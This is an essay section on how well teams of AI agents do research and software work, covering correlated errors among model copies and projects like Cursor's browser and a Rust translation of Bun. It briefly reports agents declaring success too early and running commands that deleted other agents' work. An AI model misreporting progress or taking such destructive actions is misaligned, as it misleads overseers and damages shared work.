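Shared notes might still help several agents working on the same problem. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AREAL-RSI* with teams of four agents that tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The agents ran on either GPT-6 Astra or the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, two OpenAI models whose weights stayed fixed. Each agent worked on the whole problem, and a leader agent passed findings between them.

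The notes were more careful than the messages in most team experiments. Each finding came with the test conditions, a possible explanation, the remaining uncertainty and links to the evidence. The leader could bring only one other agent into an unsolved problem, so that one puzzle wouldn't distract the whole team. It could send a solution to any agent that might use it. The receiving agents had instructions to test a finding themselves before relying on it.

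Sharing alone beat four independent agents in five of the seven combinations of task and model that produced working programs, and lost in the other two. Both losses were with Luna, and in one the final program ran 31 percent slower than the independent agents' best. When Zhou and colleagues also gave the agents different research roles, the team beat the independent agents in all seven cases, with programs that took 2 to 28 percent less time to run.

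A likely reason is that agents who read each other's findings drift towards the same idea, and different roles keep their ideas varied. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how varied the ideas were, so this remains a guess. They also ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance, and they didn't give every combination the same amount of computing. After each project the leader revised the notes and procedures for future teams, but nobody measured whether later teams did better because of them.

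### Agents that do better after forgetting

A large store of experience can also hold an agent back. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, gave agents a budget of $20 or $40 to improve a program over repeated attempts, with a score after each one. A single agent improved quickly and then stalled. Four agents working separately did the same on most tasks, as did four agents that could read each other's programs.

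The run records suggest why. In one set of runs, a team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30, and its reasoning per attempt fell from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. On another task, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, nearly always after declaring that no further progress was possible. One agent said it had reached the practical limit when its program took 1,710 steps. It later reduced this to 1,644, and a team on the same task reached 1,077.

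The operator had reset that team three times, each time discarding every agent's context and all the earlier programs except the best one. New agents then continued from that program. Teams reset this way had the best average result on all four tasks for the same money. They beat separate agents by 10 percent on average and single agents by 22 percent.

In the clearest test, Tan and colleagues started from runs that had already stalled on one programming-contest problem. They either let the agents continue or made them forget, then gave each agent 30 more attempts.

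| Agents | Gain if they continued | Gain if they forgot |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Runs with forgetting also cost half to two thirds as much, because the agents had less to read at every turn. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied a lot, so the ranking of the three arrangements is uncertain. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and other models might stall later or not at all.

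These findings conflict less with those of Zhou and colleagues than the two titles suggest. The forgetting team also shared its programs, which sometimes rescued a new idea. In one run, a fresh agent tried a very different approach that at first made the program slower. It then borrowed a small trick from another agent's code and produced the largest improvement of the round. Agents in both experiments seem to have benefited from each other's tested results. In the second, a long record of their own attempts held agents back, but the researchers didn't check whether a short list of failures would have been worth keeping.

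This complicates the idea of copying an agent together with its context. A thousand copies of an agent that has spent three days on a battery problem would all have its knowledge, but might also share its belief that nothing more will work. An operator may do better to copy the best design and a few tested findings into fresh contexts. The best design alone is enough only if it contains most of what the agents learned. This is true of a program that improves step by step, but much less true of a scientific question where the main result so far is a list of explanations that experiments have ruled out.

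The fresh agents resemble the outsiders who entered a subfield after its leading scientist died. In both cases the finished work survived, and newcomers less attached to earlier efforts took it in new directions. But the outsiders also brought training from other fields, whereas the fresh agents had the same weights as the agents they replaced. They brought no new knowledge and differed only in lacking the history that had narrowed the search.

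Prominent scientists also seem to have deterred the outsiders, while the agents were held back by their own contexts. Nobody showed that the scientists who died had run out of ideas. A count of papers also measures progress less directly than a program's score does. Forgetting is reversible for an AI system, because the operator can save the old context and go back to it if the fresh agents do worse.

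## Experiments on how alike copies of a model are

Restarting an agent clears its history but not its tendencies, because its weights stay the same. If a thousand copies all suggest the same electrolyte, the battery company has only one idea to test. If they all misread the same safety data, asking another copy won't reveal the mistake. People who trained in the same field also think alike, but no two have had the same education and career. Copies lack even those differences, so additional AI researchers may contribute less than additional human ones. In growth models, this duplication would lower λ.

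### How shared mistakes limit a vote

Suppose the company asks copies of a model whether cell designs are safe, and each copy misjudges 30 percent of them. If the copies' mistakes are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as more copies vote.

Now suppose the copies share some of their mistakes. On 20 of every 100 designs, something in the data misleads every copy. On the other 80, each copy independently errs one time in eight. A single copy is still wrong on 30 of every 100 designs, but voting helps much less.

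| Copies voting | Wrong votes if mistakes are independent | Wrong votes if mistakes are partly shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 20.0% |

Voting removes the mistakes that only some copies make and leaves the ones they all make. Nine copies provide nearly all the benefit.

A common formula converts *N* votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the correlation between two copies' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide):

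independent votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × correlation)

In *Model Capability Dominates*, an account of a mathematics competition entry, Nitarach (2026) calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 independent votes. By the same formula, a thousand attempts would count as only 3.3. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that remains no matter how many voters are added. If each voter is right 70 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.3, its formula gives an error rate of about 17 percent.

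### Thirty copies of one model

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured this effect with questions that people can only answer with a rough estimate, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. The study collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the copies' errors had been independent and as likely to be too high as too low, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 percent.

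Each answer's error has a part that all copies of the model share on that question and a part of its own. Averaging shrinks only the second:

average squared error = shared part + individual part / *N*

In the typical model, the shared part accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in errors. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only about a sixth of the shared part.

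Letting the copies discuss their answers didn't help much either. After three rounds of debate, their estimates were 93 percent closer together but the shared error was the same, so an observer could easily have mistaken the growing agreement for an improvement in accuracy.

The models were small, with 3 to 72 billion weights, and the researchers switched off any extended reasoning. A frontier model would probably make smaller errors, but the experiment can't show whether its copies would have less of their error in common.

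### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Research also includes open-ended work, such as proposing hypotheses, where many answers can be good. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much models repeat themselves on open-ended requests from chatbot users, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They had 25 models answer the same 100 requests 50 times each. They then used another model to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

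When a model answered the same request 50 times, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Responses to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for judging a score of 0.8, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study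 passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected metaphors for time from 15 models, many of them newer, and 80.5 percent of the metaphors used a river. The average similarity between metaphors from the same model was 0.805, so the problem seems to persist in newer models. However, people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and neither study had a human comparison group. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to recruit one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

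### Different models with the same wrong answers

A company could try to avoid the problem by using models from several developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models to another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time in the first set, compared with 13 percent for random choices, and 60 percent in the second, compared with 33 percent. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

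Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, and on which models and questions researchers include. Two chemists who learned from the same textbook might also choose the same wrong option. Shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause, though the cause matters for finding a remedy.

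In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that answer questions about images are statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

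Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when the models could choose from a list, but when they had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference. The written-answer result is more relevant to the battery company, because its research questions don't come with a list of options.

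### Duplicated research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) reported that only about 200 of 4,000 machine-generated ideas on a topic were not duplicates. Each new batch contained fewer new ideas, until the total number of distinct ideas leveled off. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Different ideas can sometimes score above such a threshold, and later ideas were compared with more earlier ones, so 200 may be too low. Even if the true number were 1,000, three quarters of the ideas would still have been repeats.

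More recent evidence seems to show more varied output. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, suggested one research direction for each of 24 scientists in three areas of AI. The suggestions formed 22 distinct groups, but they may have differed because each copy was given information about a different scientist.

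But 24 ideas are too few to show the repetition found among 4,000. They form 276 pairs, and two of those matched. If the model had drawn ideas at random from a fixed stock, all equally likely, that rate would suggest a stock of only about 140. Two matches are too few for a precise estimate, but they are compatible with a thousand copies mostly repeating each other.

Human groups seem to produce more varied ideas than language models do. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared the two in five datasets, on tasks such as proposing businesses or new uses for everyday objects, and the human ideas were more varied in all five. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old, and the tasks were not scientific research.

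The number of distinct ideas also overstates how many are useful. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI research tools, reports that machine-generated ideas often look weaker once somebody implements them (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

### What reduces similarity and what it costs

The easiest way to make copies less alike is to raise the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it chooses less likely tokens. In the estimation experiment, raising it from 0.4 to as much as 1.0 changed a team's error by at most about 1 percent. The extra randomness mainly adds to the individual part of the error, which averaging removes anyway.

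Nitarach tried temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2 on 50 olympiad-level problems, with eight attempts at each problem and a vote to choose the answer. The scores ranged from 37 to 40, and the highest temperature had the lowest score. But 21 runs with identical settings ranged from 34 to 42, so the differences between temperatures could be chance. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0, using a sampling method meant to keep the text coherent, and 61 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

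Changing the instructions has a larger effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the obvious metaphor, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and nobody tested whether the metaphors were good.

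In mathematics, where quality is easy to measure, varying the instructions between attempts improved scores little, if at all. For some attempts, Nitarach told the model to start with small cases, work backwards from the goal, or classify the problem first. Mixed groups of attempts scored 38 to 40, compared with an average of 39.3 for eight attempts with the usual instructions. Used alone, these strategies scored 36 to 39, so any gain in variety came with somewhat weaker attempts.

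Nitarach attributes this to the attempts' errors already being uncorrelated, citing 19 negative estimates of the correlation. But the formula used for these estimates gives −1/(*N* − 1) for any *N* attempts, so the estimates are not evidence about correlation. Different roles may help more over longer projects. In the graphics-chip experiments, four agents that shared findings reliably beat independent agents only when they also had different research roles.

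Mixing models helps if they are about equally good. Chen found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 between answers from the same model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. A vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When Chen tried every trio from a set of 15 models, regardless of accuracy, the vote did worse than the trio's best member, by an average of 2 points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of copies, but no mixture significantly beat a team of copies of the best model.

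*Fine-tuning* the copies separately, which means training each one further on different material, could change the mistakes they share. Jiang and colleagues recommend changes to training as part of the solution, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Jiang's group doesn't show that any such change works. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which training on human preferences made a model's output less varied, so a different kind of training might preserve more variety.

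The experiments on forgetting and merging suggest that a copy trained further on polymers may lose other skills, and that its weight changes become harder to combine with those of a copy trained on metals. Running the copies also costs more, because a chip can read the weights once for many copies only if the copies share those weights. Giving each copy a small set of additional weights would avoid much of this expense, but might also change its thinking less.

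Another approach is *diversity-seeking search*, in which a program keeps solutions that differ from each other, even if some score worse, so that later attempts don't all start from the current best. Seeking variety may have contributed to the slow start of the eight workers in Meta's *AIRA2*, but that comparison also changed the number of workers, so it can't show how much of the delay each change caused.

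These remedies matter less when somebody can easily check every answer. According to figures from the mathematics competition's organizers, 100 attempts by one open-weight model included a correct answer to about 49 of the 50 problems, so its copies varied enough to find nearly every solution. A vote among eight copies picked the right answer to only about 39. A company with a fast and reliable test could therefore get a lot from identical copies. If each candidate needs six months of charging and discharging, the company can test only a few, so differences among them matter much more.

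### Whether AI teams could become more varied than human ones

Trammell agrees that AI teams are much less varied than human teams today and calls this a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects AI teams to become more varied than human ones eventually, because engineers can change an artificial network far more freely than anyone can change a brain. For example, they could train one copy without any of the papers that support a field's leading theory, which would be hard to do with a student.

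More accurate models tend to share more errors, which is evidence against his view. If models converge because they learn from the same text, better models may become more alike, and a developer would have to give up some accuracy to keep them different. A less worrying explanation is that accurate models fail mostly on questions with an unusually tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Their shared errors would then be little evidence of how they would approach a new problem.

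In a direct test, researchers would fine-tune copies of a strong model on different material until the copies were about equally accurate, then give the copies and a group of human experts the same unsolved problems. They could compare how often members of each group made the same mistake and how many workable proposals each group produced. They would have to make sure the experts didn't use AI.

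Trammell's proposed experiment, in which increasingly large groups of agents work on a fixed problem, could also compare identical copies with separately trained agents. The results would support his prediction if the separately trained agents kept making progress at group sizes where identical copies mostly repeated each other's work. They would count against it if the separately trained agents had to become much worse researchers before they stopped having the same ideas.

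## Observations of AI agents at work

Companies have given teams of agents longer and larger projects than any of the controlled experiments did, and some have described in detail how the work went. Their accounts have no comparison group, and most of the writers work for companies that sell AI models or agents. But the accounts describe what slowed the agents down and what people did about it, which test scores can't show.

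### A research team inside a chatbot

Anthropic's Claude chatbot can use several agents to answer a difficult question. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains that a lead agent plans the search and starts three to five subagents, each with its own part of the question. The subagents search at the same time, each in its own context, and return only their findings. The lead agent then decides whether to search further.

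In an internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2 percent better than a single Opus 4 agent. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one at a time and failed, while the team divided up the work and succeeded.

The team also had a bigger token budget. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2 percent gap may therefore come from using more tokens, and a single agent with the same budget might have closed part of it.

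Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent research system wasted much of their effort. Some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple question, and subagents distracted each other with updates. When a lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 shortage in the car industry while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers then had the lead agent give each subagent a goal, a format for its answer and clear limits on its task. The lead agent still had to wait for the slowest subagent and couldn't redirect any of them while it waited.

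The engineers also had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's instructions. Later agents that used the new instructions finished their tasks in 40 percent less time. The British laser laboratories had lacked this kind of detail, but once one agent had written it down, every later copy could read it.

In 2025 Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for teams of AI agents, because fewer of its parts can be done at the same time and agents weren't yet good at coordinating as they worked. Less than a year later, two companies described large programs that teams of agents had written.

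### A browser and a compiler

Cursor, the code editor company, had agents build a web browser from scratch. In January 2026, its engineer Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had written over a million lines of code in close to a week. His second account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the failed early attempts to organize the agents.

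Cursor began with agents of equal rank that shared one file listing who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents wouldn't claim the same task. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them accomplished only as much as one to three would have. A version without locks reduced the waiting, but the agents still made mostly small, safe changes and avoided hard problems.

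Cursor then put one agent in charge of planning, assigning tasks, reviewing code, combining the results and deciding when the project was finished. The agent sometimes stopped for no reason, did the work itself or declared success too early. In the arrangement that finally worked, a planner divides the project among subplanners, which can divide their parts again. Workers each complete one task and send a written report to the planner that requested it, and they never communicate with each other.

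Cursor's arrangement is close to a strict chain of command, in which useful information can get lost on the way up. Cursor tried to limit this by having workers report their concerns and unexpected findings along with the code, but Lin doesn't say how often a planner missed something that another worker needed.

Cursor dropped two kinds of quality control because they slowed the agents too much. One was a central agent that checked and combined all the work, so hundreds of worker agents had to wait for it. The other was a rule that every change had to be completely correct. Under that rule, one small mistake could stop the whole project, as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors, and the agents reached about 1,000 changes an hour. Lin suggests that another agent could clean up the code before a release.

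Compiling, which turns code into a program that can run, also took up much of the time. Hundreds of agents compiling at once on one machine overloaded its disk. This delay came from the design of the program and the computer, so faster thinking would not have shortened it. In a later run, the agents split the browser into many separate parts, which let them work several times faster.

Lin says the system needed no intervention once it was running, but people had chosen the arrangement and repeatedly rewritten the instructions. When the instructions simply asked for web standards, agents spent their time on features that hardly anyone uses. An early version's design was unsuitable for a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification.

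Cursor never intended anyone to use the browser. Cursor's chief executive said it "kind of works", according to Fortune (2026). Lin reports that the project used trillions of tokens but doesn't give a dollar cost. He writes that most runs peaked at several hundred agents, while Willison's interview with him, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), gives a peak of about 2,000.

People designed Cursor's hierarchy, but agents can also organize themselves. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages without anyone asking them to organize.

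In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic asked 16 agents to write a compiler for the programming language C that could compile Linux, a widely used operating system. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, costing just under $20,000.

Carlini's agents had no leader and could not message each other. Each one claimed a task by creating a lock file named after the task. It also left notes for later agents, which started with empty contexts. Carlini's locks worked better than Cursor's, perhaps because each covered only one task, whereas Cursor's agents all had to wait for the same file.

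Splitting the work among 16 agents worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the core of Linux, which they treated as one enormous test. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the team was no better than one agent.

Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, an existing compiler. He had GCC compile most of Linux and the new compiler handle only a random selection of files. If the result didn't work, the fault lay in that selection, so different agents found different bugs. This is a small example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology. Most of the steps that had seemed to have to happen in order could happen at the same time once a person, not an agent, thought of a better way to test.

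The finished compiler passed 99 percent of the tests in most standard suites and could compile many real programs. But the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. The compiler also couldn't make one component small enough for Linux to start on ordinary PCs, so it used GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix such limitations, but new features kept breaking old ones. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

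### Translating Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

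Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and turned the results into a guide. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, so that they wouldn't simply accept the writer's reasoning.

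Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. The full run still went wrong within about two minutes, because agents were using commands that hid or deleted each other's unfinished work. He banned the commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project, since giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated all the code in about two days, writing up to 1,300 lines a minute, but none of it worked yet. Fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours, and most of the remaining time went into making the program pass its tests, so writing the code was a minor part of the job.

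Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. When he saw a recurring fault, he usually changed the instructions rather than the code. For example, agents had been writing long comments to justify makeshift solutions, so he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment. The problem disappeared within a few hours. Copies that share a bad habit can spoil a lot of work at once, but one sentence may correct them all, which would rarely happen with 64 human programmers.

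Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If he is right, the translation went about 33 times faster in calendar time. But no engineers did the same translation for comparison, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model he used. He also says that his team would never have spent a year on a translation, so the agents didn't replace work that people would otherwise have done.

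### Why existing tests help

Bun was an unusually good candidate for this method. Its tests contain more than a million separate checks and are written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both the old program and the new one. The old code specified what nearly every part of the new program should do, and each failing test gave an agent a separate problem with a quick, clear answer. Sumner says the agents did not delete or skip any tests.

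Carlini had similar advantages, since decades of work on C have produced many test programs and GCC was available for comparison. He warns that agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are imperfect, and he spent most of his effort on tests and feedback. Chris Lattner, who has created several compilers and programming languages, reviewed the result. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner thinks AI is taking over rewriting and translation, while design and judgment are becoming more important.

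Tests also miss some faults. After the translation, Bun had 19 known new faults, all of which the team has since fixed. One arose because a Zig command checks a condition in every version of a program, while the similar-looking Rust command is removed from the version that users receive. An important instruction inside the check was removed with it, so the program worked during development but failed in some cases after release.

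A battery company has no design that already meets its goals, and it can't run a million checks overnight. Its agents could use Sumner's method for the company's software, but not for cells that take months to test.

### Where the delay moves

Ordinary workplaces give a broader view than these showcase projects. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company that the researchers do not name asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

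*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company and their 196,212 pull requests. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for general trends. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with experience. The company's output per developer took ten months to nearly double. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain, and the code changes also became larger.

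Reviewing did not speed up to match. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. A larger share of the human reviews were approvals without comment. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did.

Surprisingly, the company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of its changes. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught enough mistakes, or the human reviews had never caught many. Some faults may also take longer to appear. Repairs are an incomplete measure because people also learn how a program works by reviewing each other's changes, so a company could keep its error rate low for years while fewer and fewer of its employees understood the code.

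He and colleagues regard the company as a favorable case because it paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged their use. Developers chose when to start using them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review in public AI software from 224 organizations. Changes with traces of AI authorship were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review than other changes. The gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Among people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI authorship.

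*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were merged sooner on average than people's, even though those from most of the agents studied drew more comments. The paper suggests that Codex, the fastest agent, may have received simpler tasks. A team can have a serious review problem even when changes are approved quickly, because reviewers may be reading less carefully.

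Review is only one of the steps between writing code and having people use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They measured coding activity by counting *commits*, which are saved changes to a program. Autocomplete tools raised activity by 40 percent, interactive agents brought the total gain to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's summary. App stores received more new apps without a matching rise in downloads.

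Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that each is a poor substitute for the other. This is equivalent to θ = −3 in Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks. At that value, if one of two equally important tasks improves without limit, total output rises by at most 26 percent, compared with 100 percent at Jones's typical value of −1.

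That calculation is only an illustration, because coding and the remaining work are not equal halves. The missing downloads may also have a different cause. People have limited time to spend on apps, and better tools for developers would not change that, so thousands of good new apps could still divide the same total use among them.

### What AI companies report about their own research

AI developers are among the heaviest users of AI. Anthropic says about 30,000 agents were running at a time on its main internal platform in August 2026, and that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1 percent in February. Yet Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a safety document that accompanies a new model, reported no sustained doubling of progress that the company could attribute to AI.

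All these figures are self-reported, and the company used its own models to judge how much work Claude led. The number of agents doesn't show how many were doing useful work rather than waiting for tools or repeating each other.

The figures are compatible even when taken at face value. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly, research could go only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the true speedup could be larger. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which doesn't necessarily contradict the system card, because METR attributed most, but not all, of that acceleration to AI.

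### Science outside software

In mathematics, the equivalent of software tests is a proof assistant, a program that can check every step of a suitably written proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two results from large groups of agents. In August 2026 Anthropic reported progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about where certain points, called zeros, lie. The best previous proof showed that about 42 percent of these zeros lie on the predicted line, and Claude raised this to more than 66 percent with about 60 subagents. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, and a proof assistant checked it.

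In September OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents took 88 hours, and it took another 17 to translate the proof into a form that a proof assistant could check and to run the check. Independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about it later that month. The proof assistant can check that each step follows from earlier ones, but people still have to make sure that the statement it checked is the one OpenAI claims to have proved.

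Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own groups of agents at Purdue University. They gave the agents a field or topic, access to published papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making useful progress, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in what they checked, but estimate that a full review would take them months.

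Their article is a commentary on their own project, so it can't establish how much of the output is correct or new, but it shows how easily two people can end up with more results than they can read. They also cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists. Of those who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

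In a sixth area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments that nobody has carried out yet. Adding more reviewers wouldn't show whether these ideas work, because that requires running the experiments.

Experiments can limit how fast an AI agent works even when they run on a computer. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent try to improve the design of an image-recognition network. The agent proposed a change, wrote the code, started a training run and waited for it to finish. The agent kept the new design if it performed better and otherwise went back to the previous one.

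The project took about ten weeks and 150 runs. A typical run lasted 2.5 hours, and the longest took six days. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Safdar and Saadeldin allowed only one run at a time so they could tell what each change had done. With more computers, the agent could have tested several ideas at once, but it would have had to choose some of them before seeing the results of the others.

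People made none of the detailed decisions, but they stepped in when the agent stopped making progress. They gave it access to published research and later told it to try bolder ideas. Progress resumed after they expanded its access, even though the model was the same. Several things changed at once in this single run, so the access alone may not have been responsible. Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of the agent's caution on their own rule, which rewarded immediate improvement and discarded ideas that might have led to gains later.

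### How quickly institutions can change

Even a correct, tested result has little effect until people adopt it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will keep AI's effects gradual. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. That spread depends on how fast people and organizations can change their habits, skills and rules, which better models do little to speed up.

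Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganized the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because organizations and regulators require evidence that a system is reliable.

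The company that doubled its output offers some support for this view, since its developers needed months of practice even with unlimited access to AI tools. But ten months is much shorter than the decades electricity took. The gains were largest in code projects started since 2022 and barely present in older ones, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in fitting AI into what already exists.

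A new organization could avoid that difficulty. Patel's fully automated company would have no staff to retrain and no old habits to change. When Cursor's central reviewer held up hundreds of workers, the engineers removed it, whereas a human company would have had to reassign people and persuade managers to give up control. If such organizations did better, they could take customers from older companies that had not adapted.

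Cursor could tolerate errors because nobody depended on its browser. A company that sells batteries to airlines can't make that choice on its own. It could replace its internal reviewers with agents, but it would still need an aviation regulator's approval, customers who trust the batteries and insurers willing to cover them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for institutions outside the company than for habits inside it.

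These outside limits aren't fixed either. As the number of changes grew, the software company in the study by He and colleagues let more of them through without human review, and a regulator with too many applications might do something similar.
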